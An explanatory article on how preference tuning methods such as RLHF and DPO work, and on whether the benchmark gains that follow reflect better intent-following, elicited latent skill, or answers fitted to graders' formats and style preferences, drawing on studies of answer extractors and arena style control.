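# When preference tuning raises benchmark scores: better intent-following, unlocked skill or format fitting?

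## What is preference tuning, and what can a higher score after it mean?

Preference tuning trains a language model on comparisons. A person or another model looks at two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the preferred response and less likely to produce the rejected one. Developers use the method mainly to make chat assistants more helpful and less harmful. It also tends to raise scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of questions researchers use to compare models, even in school mathematics, where taste seems to matter little. A higher score may mean that the model does more of what people want, that it now shows skill it already had, or that its answers are no better but fit the benchmark's scoring method.

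### How the training works

*An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) describes a language model as a system that assigns probabilities to text. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, and it produces a whole response by repeating that step. Pretraining fits these predictions to an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it continues text, so it may well follow an exam question with a second exam question.

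Post-training covers everything that developers do to a model after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate responses written by people or stronger models. Good examples are expensive to produce. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Developers therefore also use preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response.

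Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such pairs in two steps. Developers first train a reward model, often a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer that produces a single number, to score preferred responses higher than rejected ones. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The ideas behind RLHF are older than language models, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces them to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the language model directly on a stored set of pairs, without a separate reward model or newly generated responses.

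Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a separate method from preference tuning. A program checks each response, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution, so RLVR needs neither preference pairs nor a judge. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version that gave a correct response a reward of 10 and an incorrect one 0. Much of the clearest evidence on whether tuning adds skill comes from RLVR, but it applies only partly to preference tuning, which rewards whichever response the judge picked, whether or not it is correct.

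### What the training aims at

To turn choices into numbers, developers have to assume something about how the choices come about. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / ( exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)) )

x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two responses, and the reward r(x, y) is a number for how good y is as a reply to x. Each response's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each response wins half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95% of the time. Training a reward model means finding the r that makes the judges' actual choices as probable as possible, so the reward summarizes what judges chose. If they lean towards long or confident answers, r will be higher for those answers, and nothing in the formula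 separates this preference from a preference for correct answers.

The language model then has to earn reward without straying too far from where it started:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

π is the model being trained, and π(y | x) is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. The reference model π₀ is a frozen copy from before preference tuning, normally the SFT model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over responses generated by π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they drift apart. Developers choose a positive number β that sets how strongly this drift is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and because without the penalty the model being trained could collapse onto a handful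 of high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The term Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the tuned probability of a response is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). Lambert's *Lecture 6* gives a short proof. Dividing the objective by β and reversing its sign turns the task into minimising the average of log π − log( π₀ · exp(r/β) ). Dividing π₀ · exp(r/β) by Z(x) makes it a proper probability distribution. The quantity to minimise is then the KL divergence between π and that distribution, plus a term that does not depend on π. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, only when the two distributions are the same, so the best π is that distribution.

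Suppose, for example, that only two responses are possible, that the reference model gives the right one 20% of the time, and that the right response has a reward 1 higher than the wrong one. With β at 0.5, the odds of the right response are multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.4, and its probability rises to 65%. With β at 5, it rises only to 23%, and with β at 0.1, it comes close to certainty. At the smaller values of β, scores on a test that allowed one attempt would improve greatly, although the model could produce the right response from the start.

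DPO comes from running the solution backwards. Solving it for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). Put into the Bradley-Terry model, the Z terms cancel, because both responses answer the same prompt. With y₁ as the preferred response and y₂ as the rejected one, the quantity to minimise is

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x) ) − β log( π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x) ) )

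where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each training step widens the gap between the two responses, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, reports that reinforcement learning methods come out slightly ahead of DPO in controlled comparisons, and that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data. Findings about DPO therefore usually bear on RLHF as well.

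The exact solution multiplies reference probabilities, so a response with a probability of zero would stay at zero. Ideal preference tuning therefore seems to only redistribute probability among responses the model could already write. This fits what Manning, the publisher of Lambert's textbook, calls the book's "elicitation" view, that base models already hold much knowledge and capability, which post-training extracts and shapes.

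The formula supports this view less than it seems to. A language model gives almost every string some tiny probability, so a proof that the reference model would write once in a trillion attempts also counts as something it "could already write". Real training also doesn't reach the ideal solution, because it works from a limited set of pairs and each update changes weights that affect every other prompt. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so, as Lambert points out, the probability of the preferred response can fall if that of the rejected one falls faster. Some researchers suspect that the freed probability goes to behaviour that none of the pairs addressed. Only experiments can show what tuning did to a given model.

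### Three readings of a gain

Format fitting means scoring higher by matching a benchmark's answer form, type of task or grader preferences, without giving better answers. Many mathematics benchmarks use a program called an answer extractor to find the final answer in the model's text. A model that writes the right number in the middle of a sentence may get no credit, then get full credit after tuning teaches it to end with the number in a box. The grader can also be another language model that favors headings and long explanations. If format fitting is the cause, the gain should shrink when a different grader scores the same answers. But if both graders have the same preferences, the gain may persist even though the answers are no better.

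A model has a latent skill when it has an ability that does not show under ordinary prompting, and elicitation means getting that ability to show. If preference tuning raised a score by eliciting a latent skill, the untuned model should be able to reach the same answers in another way, such as through a better prompt, repeated attempts, or a little training on unrelated examples. Finding a way that works is good evidence for this explanation. Failing to find one is weaker evidence against it, because researchers may not have tried the right prompt, but failure after a thorough search begins to suggest that the tuning taught the model something new.

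Better intent-following means that when a model could readily do either of two things, it more often does the one people want. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A language model should be aware of the misconception, but nobody wants it to assert the misconception in half of its answers on the subject. Similarly, a model may be able to write exactly three paragraphs and still fail to do so when asked. If tuning improved intent-following, the model's behaviour should change on choices like these, in the direction that users or developers want, while tasks beyond its ability should stay beyond it.

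A single gain can combine all three effects. Imagine a model that solves 31 of 100 problems before tuning and 43 after it. In four of the twelve new successes, the old model had the right answer in a form that the extractor missed. In another five, the old model finds the answer if the prompt tells it to work step by step. In the last three, the old model gave only a hint when the user had asked for a full solution. The score rises by twelve points however these successes are divided, which makes the split hard to recover. The categories can also overlap, since a model that starts to show its working may be both using a latent skill and doing what people asked.

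The reason a score rose matters in practice. If tuning mostly draws out existing skill, then pretraining limits how good a model can get, and a laboratory that wants a model to be better at mathematics should spend its money on pretraining. If tuning mostly fits the format, researchers who rank tuning methods by benchmark score may be ranking them by how well they teach the answer format. Safety claims also depend on why the score rose, since a developer can present a gain in general capability as progress in safety, which critics call safetywashing. Evaluators testing whether a model could help with something dangerous need to know how far an ordinary score understates its ability, because anyone who has the weights can tune the model again.

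### A worked case: Tülu 3 8B

Tülu 3 is a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024. The 8-billion-parameter version is far from the state of the art today, but it is useful because the institute published the data, the code and the model after each stage of training, so outsiders can measure what preference tuning alone did.

Lambert and colleagues ran SFT on Meta's base model Llama 3.1 8B with about 939,000 prompts, then applied DPO with 271,409 preference pairs. Their variant of DPO divides each log-ratio by the length of the response to curb a bias towards long answers. For most pairs, four models drawn from a pool answered a prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred response, and a randomly chosen lower-rated answer became the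 rejected one. The "before" model in this comparison is the SFT model, not the base model, so it had already trained on many worked examples.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) measured both models on eleven benchmarks for comparison with their own experiments, which used preference pairs from much weaker models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before DPO | After DPO |
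|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 66.1 | 69.8 |
| PopQA | Recall of facts, many of them about obscure people and things | 29.6 | 30.3 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 31.2 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 76.0 | 84.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | How often a judge model prefers the response to one from GPT-4 Turbo, with a correction for length | 12.2 | 32.8 |
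| IFEval | Instructions that a program can check, such as a set number of paragraphs | 71.3 | 80.4 |
| BigBench-Hard (BBH) | Difficult reasoning puzzles | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| DROP | Reading a passage and reasoning over its details | 61.2 | 62.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions | 46.8 | 56.1 |
| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions, with ten attempts at each | 86.2 | 84.7 |
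| HumanEval+ | The same tasks with stricter checks | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| Average | | 57.2 | 63.0 |

The benchmarks contribute very unequally to the average gain. AlpacaEval 2, the only one here on which a model judges the responses, accounts for about a third of the total gain. Together with MATH, TruthfulQA, IFEval and GSM8K, it accounts for more than nine tenths. Scores on recall of obscure facts and on reasoning puzzles hardly changed.

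Small changes in the table deserve little weight, because Lambert and colleagues ran the same two models through the same evaluation suite and got slightly different numbers. In their measurements, BBH fell by a point and HumanEval+ fell from 81.4 to 78.6, whereas Geng and colleagues saw HumanEval+ rise. The large gains appear in both sets of measurements, but not at every model size. Preference tuning raised the 70-billion-parameter Tülu's MATH score from 53.7 to 62.3 but lowered the 405-billion-parameter model's score from 63.4 to 59.9.

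However, Geng and colleagues found that the average score on six safety tests, which are separate from the eleven, fell from 93.2 to 87.3. Most of the drop came from weaker resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals.

Some of the gains have an obvious possible cause in the training data. Nearly a third of the preference pairs came from two sets that Lambert and colleagues built around the kinds of constraint that IFEval uses, so a higher IFEval score could reflect better instruction-following in general or just practice at those constraints. The eleven-point rise in MATH is harder to explain. RLVR cannot account for it, because the team applied RLVR only afterwards, and it then added less than two points. The preference data included mathematical prompts, but the team used GPT-4o's ratings, not an answer key, to choose the winning responses. When the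 team tried adding a set of pairs made specially for mathematics, the mathematics scores did not improve, and they left it out of the final mix.

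## How much of a gain comes from giving answers in the form the grader expects?

Answer extractors search a model's response for set patterns. One common extractor takes the contents of the last `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around a result. Others look for a line starting with "Answer:" or take the last number in the text. The scoring program then compares the extracted answer with the key, and it usually marks a response wrong if the extractor found no answer.

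*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example of a correct answer that earns no credit. On a question about a runner's average speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After RLVR, the model ended with the letter B in a box. Both answers are right, but the MATH benchmark's own answer extractor reads only boxes, so only the second scores.

Extractors also sometimes give credit by mistake. The one from Open-Reasoner-Zero returns the whole response when it finds no boxed answer. Lyu's scoring then compares only the first character with the key, so a response that happens to open with the word "Answer" counts as a choice of option A. These accidental matches earned credit for about 7% of the base models' multiple-choice responses and 5% of the trained models'. Language-model graders don't depend on such patterns, but they favor certain styles,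 which distorts scores in another way.

### Scoring the same answers twice

To measure how much of a gain is format fitting of this kind, Lyu took the outputs of models before and after training and scored them twice, once with an extractor copied from public evaluation code (h) and once with a fixed extractor (ω) that accepts an answer in more than one form. Writing acc(m, e) for the accuracy of model m under extractor e, the quantities are

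reported gain = acc(trained, h) − acc(base, h)

fixed-extractor gain = acc(trained, ω) − acc(base, ω)

format gain = reported gain − fixed-extractor gain

format share = format gain / reported gain

The fixed extractor first looks for a letter in a box. If there is none, it looks for phrases such as "the answer is" and "Answer:", then a line that holds only the letter, then the words "option" and "choice". If none of these matches, it extracts no answer. A looser program that accepted any letter would extract answers from responses that contain none, and it might do so more often for one model than for the other.

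The developers of the trained models in this study applied RLVR, not preference tuning, directly to base models, without SFT first. Lyu tested each model on up to 500 questions from each of eight benchmarks, using two prompts, one of which asked for the final answer in a box. The main result concerns three multiple-choice benchmarks outside the models' training domain of mathematics: MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

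The rows below show how much the ARC-Challenge results for the two models from the speed example depend on the extractor. Every row scores the same 1,000 responses, 500 from each model.

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain after RLVR (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | The last box only | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last box, otherwise the whole response | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | A box, or an answer stated in the text | +9.8 |
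| Qwen2.5-Math | A box first, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | A line of the form "Answer: B" | −1.8 |

With the MATH extractor as h, the format gain is 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 points, and the format share is 20.8 / 30.6, or 68%. The remaining 9.8 points still overstate the gain that isn't due to format, because the fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's responses but in only 7 of the trained model's. This was mainly because the base model often wrote out its chosen option on a separate line, which the fixed extractor's rules don't cover. The Qwen2.5-Math extractor finds the correct answer in 43 of those 56 responses. Nearly all of the 30.6-point gain on this benchmark may therefore come from a change in format.

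Lyu made 46 comparisons using four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. Each comparison covered one pair on one benchmark, with one prompt and one public extractor. The average reported gain was 22.5 points, and the average fixed-extractor gain was 4.0. The pooled format share was 82%, with a 95% interval from 77% to 87%. Lyu calculated this share by dividing the sum of the format gains by the sum of the reported gains, which keeps comparisons with tiny gains from dominating.

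The format gain arose because the trained models boxed their answers more often. Among responses in which the fixed extractor found an answer, 58% of the trained models' contained a box, against 27% of the base models'. A prompt that asked for a box helped the base models only somewhat, and the format share with that prompt was still 79%. The improvement in mathematics was not a format gain, because both kinds of model boxed 96% to 97% of their answers on MATH-500 and GSM8K, and the box-only extractors gave almost exactly the same gain as the fixed one.

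Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so its rules could have produced the result. As a check, two language models extracted answers from 2,720 of the responses, and a third settled their disagreements. The two weren't shown the right answers or which model had written each response. When the fixed extractor had found a letter, they found the same one 98.6% of the time. In about a tenth of all the responses, they found an answer that the extractor had missed, and those answers were more often right for the trained models. Using the language models' answers, the format share is 77%. The sample is too small to show whether that differs from 82%, and no person has checked those answers.

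The 82% figure depends as much on the extractors as on the models. The two extractors that look only for boxed answers give shares of 85% and 83% on their own comparisons, while Qwen2.5-Math's gives 56%. The developers of most of these models used a script based on Qwen2.5-Math's code for their published results, so the 82% figure does not estimate how much those results are inflated. Lyu also pooled only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain. Including every comparison with a non-zero gain lowers the share to 75%.

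The result also did not hold for a larger model. For Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with an RLVR recipe called DAPO, the format share was 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. When prompted to box its answers, this base model boxed 99% of them, compared with 42% for the base models in the main result, so training could barely raise the rate. Lyu had said in advance that a share below 40% on this pair would limit the finding to models of 7 billion parameters and below. With only one pair, we can't tell whether size, the training recipe or the base model made the difference.

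The mechanism could operate in preference tuning too, because any training that moves answers into the expected place will raise the score, but the size of the effect may differ. RLVR rewards a model only when a program finds the right answer, so it directly trains the model to use the form that the program can read. Lyu cites an experiment in which Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded a model just for writing a box, whatever was in it. Its MATH-500 score rose by 13.8 points, about half as much as under a reward for correct answers. A preference judge doesn't need the answer to be in a box. Preference tuning also usually starts from an SFT model, which may already have learned the form.

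### A 35-point gain on MATH

In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) started with a supervised fine-tuned model of 30 billion parameters, built for English and eight Indic languages. They trained it further using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics, structured output, tool use and multiple-choice questions. Its score on the 5,000 MATH problems rose by 34.8 points.

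| | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a boxed answer | 55.2% | 91.6% |
| Accuracy of responses with a boxed answer | 91.1% | 92.6% |
| Accuracy of responses without one | 1.5% | 11.4% |

If b is the proportion of responses with a box, a the accuracy of those responses and u the accuracy of the rest, then

score = b · a + (1 − b) · u

This gives 0.552 × 91.1 + 0.448 × 1.5, or about 51, before RLVR and 0.916 × 92.6 + 0.084 × 11.4, or about 86, after it. The rise in b, at the old accuracy, contributes (0.916 − 0.552) × 91.1, or about 33 points, which is 95% of the gain. Higher accuracy among boxed answers adds 1.4 points, and more credit for unboxed answers adds 0.3.

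The arithmetic doesn't establish that the model could already solve the problems and only learned to put its answers in boxes, and Raj and colleagues warn against reading it that way. They did not check whether the unboxed answers were correct, and the set of problems that get a boxed answer may change during training. The model might write a box only when it reaches a solution, in which case the boxed problems would be the easier ones and its 91% accuracy on them couldn't be used to estimate its accuracy on the others.

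If every answer the earlier model boxed stayed boxed and just as accurate, the trained model must have been right on about 95% of the problems it newly boxed. The gain comes from format if the earlier model had already written those right answers in plain text. If it had instead made a reasoning error or stopped before reaching an answer, training improved more than the format. Rescoring the stored responses with a second extractor, as Lyu did, could show which explanation is right, but Raj and colleagues have not run that test.

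An early trial by Lyu shows that the second possibility is real. Under a different prompt, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave no readable answer in 45% of its responses to MMLU questions, and its RLVR version gave none in 24%. When they did answer, the two were about equally accurate, at 55.8% and 56.7%. The format share in this trial was only 31%, because Lyu's formula does not treat whether a model states an answer as a matter of format. The extra points don't show greater knowledge of the subjects either. But users who ask a question want an answer, so this part of the gain looks more like better intent-following.

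### Preference tuning on a model's own debates

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) uses a method closer to ordinary preference tuning. Three copies of a model answer a question, read one another's reasoning and answer again. Responses that agree with the majority are labelled preferred, and the others are labelled rejected. The researchers then train the model with DPO or with KTO, a related method that uses unpaired responses labelled good or bad. The preferences come from a vote rather than from a person or a judge model, but the training step is the usual one, and the models had already been instruction-tuned.

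Samanta and colleagues scored responses with a strict extractor that accepts only boxed answers, and with a relaxed one that also accepts phrases like "The answer is A". The difference between the two scores is the accuracy a model loses through formatting. Subtracting the fall in that loss from the gain in the strict score leaves the gain in the relaxed score, which is the same calculation as Lyu's.

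| Model | Benchmark | Total gain | Due to formatting | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B | CommonsenseQA | 59.6 | 38.2 | 21.4 |
| Qwen 2B | GPQA (science) | 16.3 | 4.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen 2B | MathQA | 21.4 | 5.2 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3B | CommonsenseQA | 11.0 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3B | GPQA (science) | 10.7 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3B | MathQA | 17.0 | 3.0 | 14.0 |

The largest gain, Qwen 2B's rise from 3.8% to 63.4% on CommonsenseQA, is also the least trustworthy. The questions have five options, so blind guessing would score about 20%, and a starting score far below that did not measure common sense. Before training, 38.8% of the responses gave the right answer in the wrong form, and afterwards only 0.6% did. Formatting accounts for 64% of this gain and 18% to 51% of the others.

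Samanta and colleagues overstate the role of better reasoning when they attribute the remaining gain to it. They cut off every response at 256 tokens, perhaps 200 words, and preference tuning taught the models to write more briefly. Three quarters of the untrained Qwen model's CommonsenseQA responses hit the limit. The researchers estimate that letting those responses finish would have added 18.6 points on this benchmark. If no response counts as both cut off and badly formatted, only 2.8 of the 59.6 points remain.

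The paper puts the effect of cut-off responses near zero for most other benchmarks, but its tests with longer limits don't support this. Doubling the limit to 512 tokens raised the Qwen model's MATH score before preference tuning from 10.4 to 32.8. Llama 3B's 10.8-point gain on GSM8K became a 0.2-point loss when the model had 512 tokens both with and without preference tuning.

With a limit of 2,048 tokens, which no response reached, training still raised Qwen 2B's accuracy from 38.9% to 45.2% on MATH and from 48.9% to 71.3% on GSM8K. Those runs don't measure the effect of formatting separately, but formatting losses on MathQA were only about five points, so missing boxes are unlikely to explain most of the 22-point gain on GSM8K. Preference tuning probably did improve these small models' answers, but by much less than the main results suggest.

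A prompt can produce the same kind of gain without training. *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (Chen, Chen and Kong, 2026) tested models on requests to call a software function. A model may choose the right function and inputs but still fail because it labels them `function_name` and `parameters` when the scorer requires `name` and `arguments`. Adding written advice drawn from successful attempts raised Qwen3-8B's score by 11.3 points, but by only 3.7 when the scorer accepted equivalent labels. A short prompt that specified only the output form raised the score under the ordinary scoring by 21.3 points.

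Researchers could run the same control for preference tuning by giving the untuned model an exact description of the expected form. If its score then matches the tuned model's, the gain did not require training. A lower score is harder to interpret, because the model may not have followed the description. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the form-only prompt lowered the score of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 by 8 points. They also consider following a format a useful skill in itself, because real software may reject a call with the wrong labels, as the benchmark does.

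### Familiarity with a type of task

Models learn the form of an answer quickly. In *WildSci*, Liu, Nathani and colleagues (2026) trained small models with RLVR on multiple-choice questions drawn from scientific papers, and tracked how often an extractor could find an answer in the models' responses to MMLU-Pro. It found one in 88.9% of responses after five training steps and in about 95% after twenty, while accuracy kept rising long after that. Liu and colleagues conclude that the later gains reflect better reasoning.

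A model may also put its answer letter where the grader expects it every time but have had little practice at comparing ten listed options. Such practice could raise its scores on every multiple-choice test without adding to its knowledge of chemistry or law. No answer extractor can detect this effect, because the answers do become more accurate.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training. This differs from contamination, in which the test questions themselves leak into the training data. Developers train on the test task when they add exam-style questions to the pretraining text, or choose their data mix by its effect on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but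 it complicates comparisons. The Tülu 3 preference pairs that Lambert and colleagues built around the kinds of constraint in IFEval fit the definition.

To see how much this matters, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, some trained before November 2023 and some after, when developers had begun to describe such practices in their reports. They fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

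where A is accuracy, C is the computation spent on pretraining, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, r is the score from guessing, and N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one. The coefficient θ is then the newer models' advantage at equal computation. It came to 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from zero. The older models had improved far more than the newer ones, in many cases from chance accuracy. The researchers also reproduced the advantage artificially by giving the task training to only some copies of the older models. Those copies scored 8.6 points higher than the others on MMLU and 22.3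 points higher on GSM8K, but the difference disappeared once all the copies had further task training.

Another experiment changed the test format but kept the models the same. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, are usually scored without showing the model a list of options. The option with the highest probability as a continuation of the question counts as the model's answer. Scored this way, newer models were no better than older ones. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and made the same questions multiple choice, the newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. Memory of the test questions is unlikely to explain this, since the questions had not changed. Answer extraction doesn't explain the lead on MMLU either, because the standard MMLU task in the software they used compares the probabilities of the options and, as Lyu notes, doesn't use generated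 text.

These experiments compare base models with one another, not a model before and after preference tuning, although the researchers report similar findings for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. They are relevant to preference tuning because preference data also consists largely of questions and answers. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of such pairs has practiced answering questions, whatever else it has learned.

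### Does equal preparation remove a confound or an achievement?

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) turned the remedy into a general procedure in which every model trains on the same examples from a benchmark's training set before being tested on that benchmark. They applied it to 61 base and instruction-tuned models on 24 benchmarks, which required 1,464 fine-tuned models, and checked whether the benchmarks ranked the models in the same order.

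Kendall's τ measures agreement between two benchmarks as the proportion of model pairs they put in the same order minus the proportion they put in opposite orders. Average τ rose from 0.52 under ordinary testing to 0.76 after equal training. Ignoring ties, this means the average share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order rose from about 76% to about 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For base models, the scores after training also corresponded to how well each model had predicted text beforehand, which supports the view that pretraining largely determines the performance a model can reach.

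Equal training also brought instruction-tuned models closer to the base models they came from. On one question-answering benchmark, Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version ranked 1st and 17th under ordinary testing, and 1st and 2nd after equal training. Qwen2.5-14B and its instruction-tuned version went from 2nd and 24th to 3rd and 4th. Ordinary testing had made tuning look harmful in these cases, so equal training can remove apparent losses as well as gains. Lyu describes a related experiment in which Kun Wang and Reinhard Heckel (2026) used reinforcement learning to adapt every model to a benchmark's task before scoring it, and the gap between tuned models and their base models largely disappeared.

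Whether giving both models equal practice corrects the comparison depends on what the score is meant to show. If a laboratory says that preference tuning made its model better at mathematics, extra practice with word problems is a confound, and equal practice is a fair way to remove it. But if the claim is that the tuned model is more useful as it stands, the extra practice should count, because people do not fine-tune a chat assistant before each question. Zhang and colleagues similarly present their method as a measure of a model's potential after adaptation, and keep ordinary testing for its performance when deployed.

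Even as a test of skill, the method may remove real gains along with those that come from familiarity. Suppose preference tuning taught a model to check its arithmetic, and both the tuned and the untuned model then trained on 600,000 worked problems. The untuned model might learn to check its arithmetic from those problems. The gap would then close, and the tuning would appear to have supplied only familiarity. Higher agreement between benchmarks doesn't rule this out, because heavy training could make every benchmark measure mainly how well a model learns from fine-tuning.

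A gap that remains after equal training is therefore better evidence than one that closes, because it means the tuned model has something that extensive practice did not give the other model. A closed gap is easier to interpret when the change that closed it was small, such as a second extractor, a sentence describing the output form, or the same questions in a different layout, since none of these could teach a model arithmetic.

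The choice of remedy matters most for benchmarks of instruction-following. On GSM8K one can separate familiarity with word problems from skill at arithmetic, but IFEval tests whether a model does what the prompt says, so a model trained on checkable instructions has practised part of what preference tuning is meant to teach. Giving the untuned model the same practice would reduce the measured gain, but some of the gain it removed would be a real improvement in following instructions.

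## How much of a gain comes from style that judges prefer?

Open-ended chat has no answer key, so chat benchmarks count how often judges prefer one model's response to another's, the same kind of pairwise choice that preference tuning trains on. Format fitting here means winning more often because of a response's length, layout or tone. If the benchmark's judges have the same tastes as the judges who labeled the training data, tuning will raise the score whether or not those tastes track quality.

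On LMArena, which launched as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes on which answer is better. The site fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes to give each language model a strength rating. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning, and a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the time.

In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 fixed instructions with its own. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how much length could distort the result. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of the time against its own ordinary answers when told to be as concise as possible, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

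Human voters also tend to prefer longer answers. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), a response 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people compared answers from models that ten AI agents had each post-trained from the same base model, and the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. Arena's *Sentiment Control* reports that tone also affects votes, with very enthusiastic responses beating neutral ones 64% of the time.

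### Taking style out of the score

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the correction that LMArena uses, and Huang and colleagues note that it has been the leaderboard's default since May 2025. It adds style differences to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A wins) = σ( s_A − s_B + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄ )

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models and σ is the logistic function. The four z terms describe how the two responses differ in length and in their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. LMSYS first computes each z as (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B), where f_A and f_B are the feature's values in the two responses. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between responses of 20 and 40 tokens than between 500 and 520. LMSYS then rescales each difference so that the weights w are comparable. The regression fits the strengths and weights together, choosing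 the values that make the recorded votes most probable. The leaderboard ranks models by s alone, which estimates how they would fare if their responses matched in style.

In the 2024 data, length had a weight of 0.249, so if two models were equally strong, a response longer by one standard deviation would have a 56% chance of winning. The correction moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

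Dubois and colleagues treat length in much the same way. They fit a regression that predicts the judge's choices from the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length, then set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate. With this control, GPT-4 Turbo's score ranges only from 41.9% to 51.6% as the prompt changes from concise to detailed. Tülu 3's large gain on AlpacaEval 2 is measured after this correction, so a general preference for longer answers is unlikely to explain most of it. Because the correction covers only length, a preference for headings or lists could still explain most of the gain.

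The style weights are less stable than the formula suggests. Huang and colleagues estimated them separately for two rounds of voting held within weeks of each other and compared them with the 2024 values.

| Feature | LMArena, 2024 | First round, 2026 | Second round, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

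Some of this is noise, since the 2026 rounds had only 795 and 1,096 usable votes. But the features also occur together, so the estimated effect of each depends on which others are in the regression. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, examined about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. A one-standard-deviation lead in bold text went with 27% higher odds of winning when bold was the only style feature in the regression. The figure fell to 19% when the other formatting features were included, and to 11% when length and vocabulary were added. The full correction moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but did not bring the ranking measurably closer to capability benchmarks.

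Style control can also remove credit for real quality. LMSYS gives the example of a worked explanation, which lengthens a response to a reasoning question and may also make it more accurate. When longer responses win, the regression attributes the wins to length, even if accuracy contributed. It can also miss some effects of style, because its four features don't include tone. When Arena added emoji and sentiment to the regression, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking. A gain that remains under style control may therefore overstate or understate the improvement in content.

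### Gemma 2 before and after SimPO

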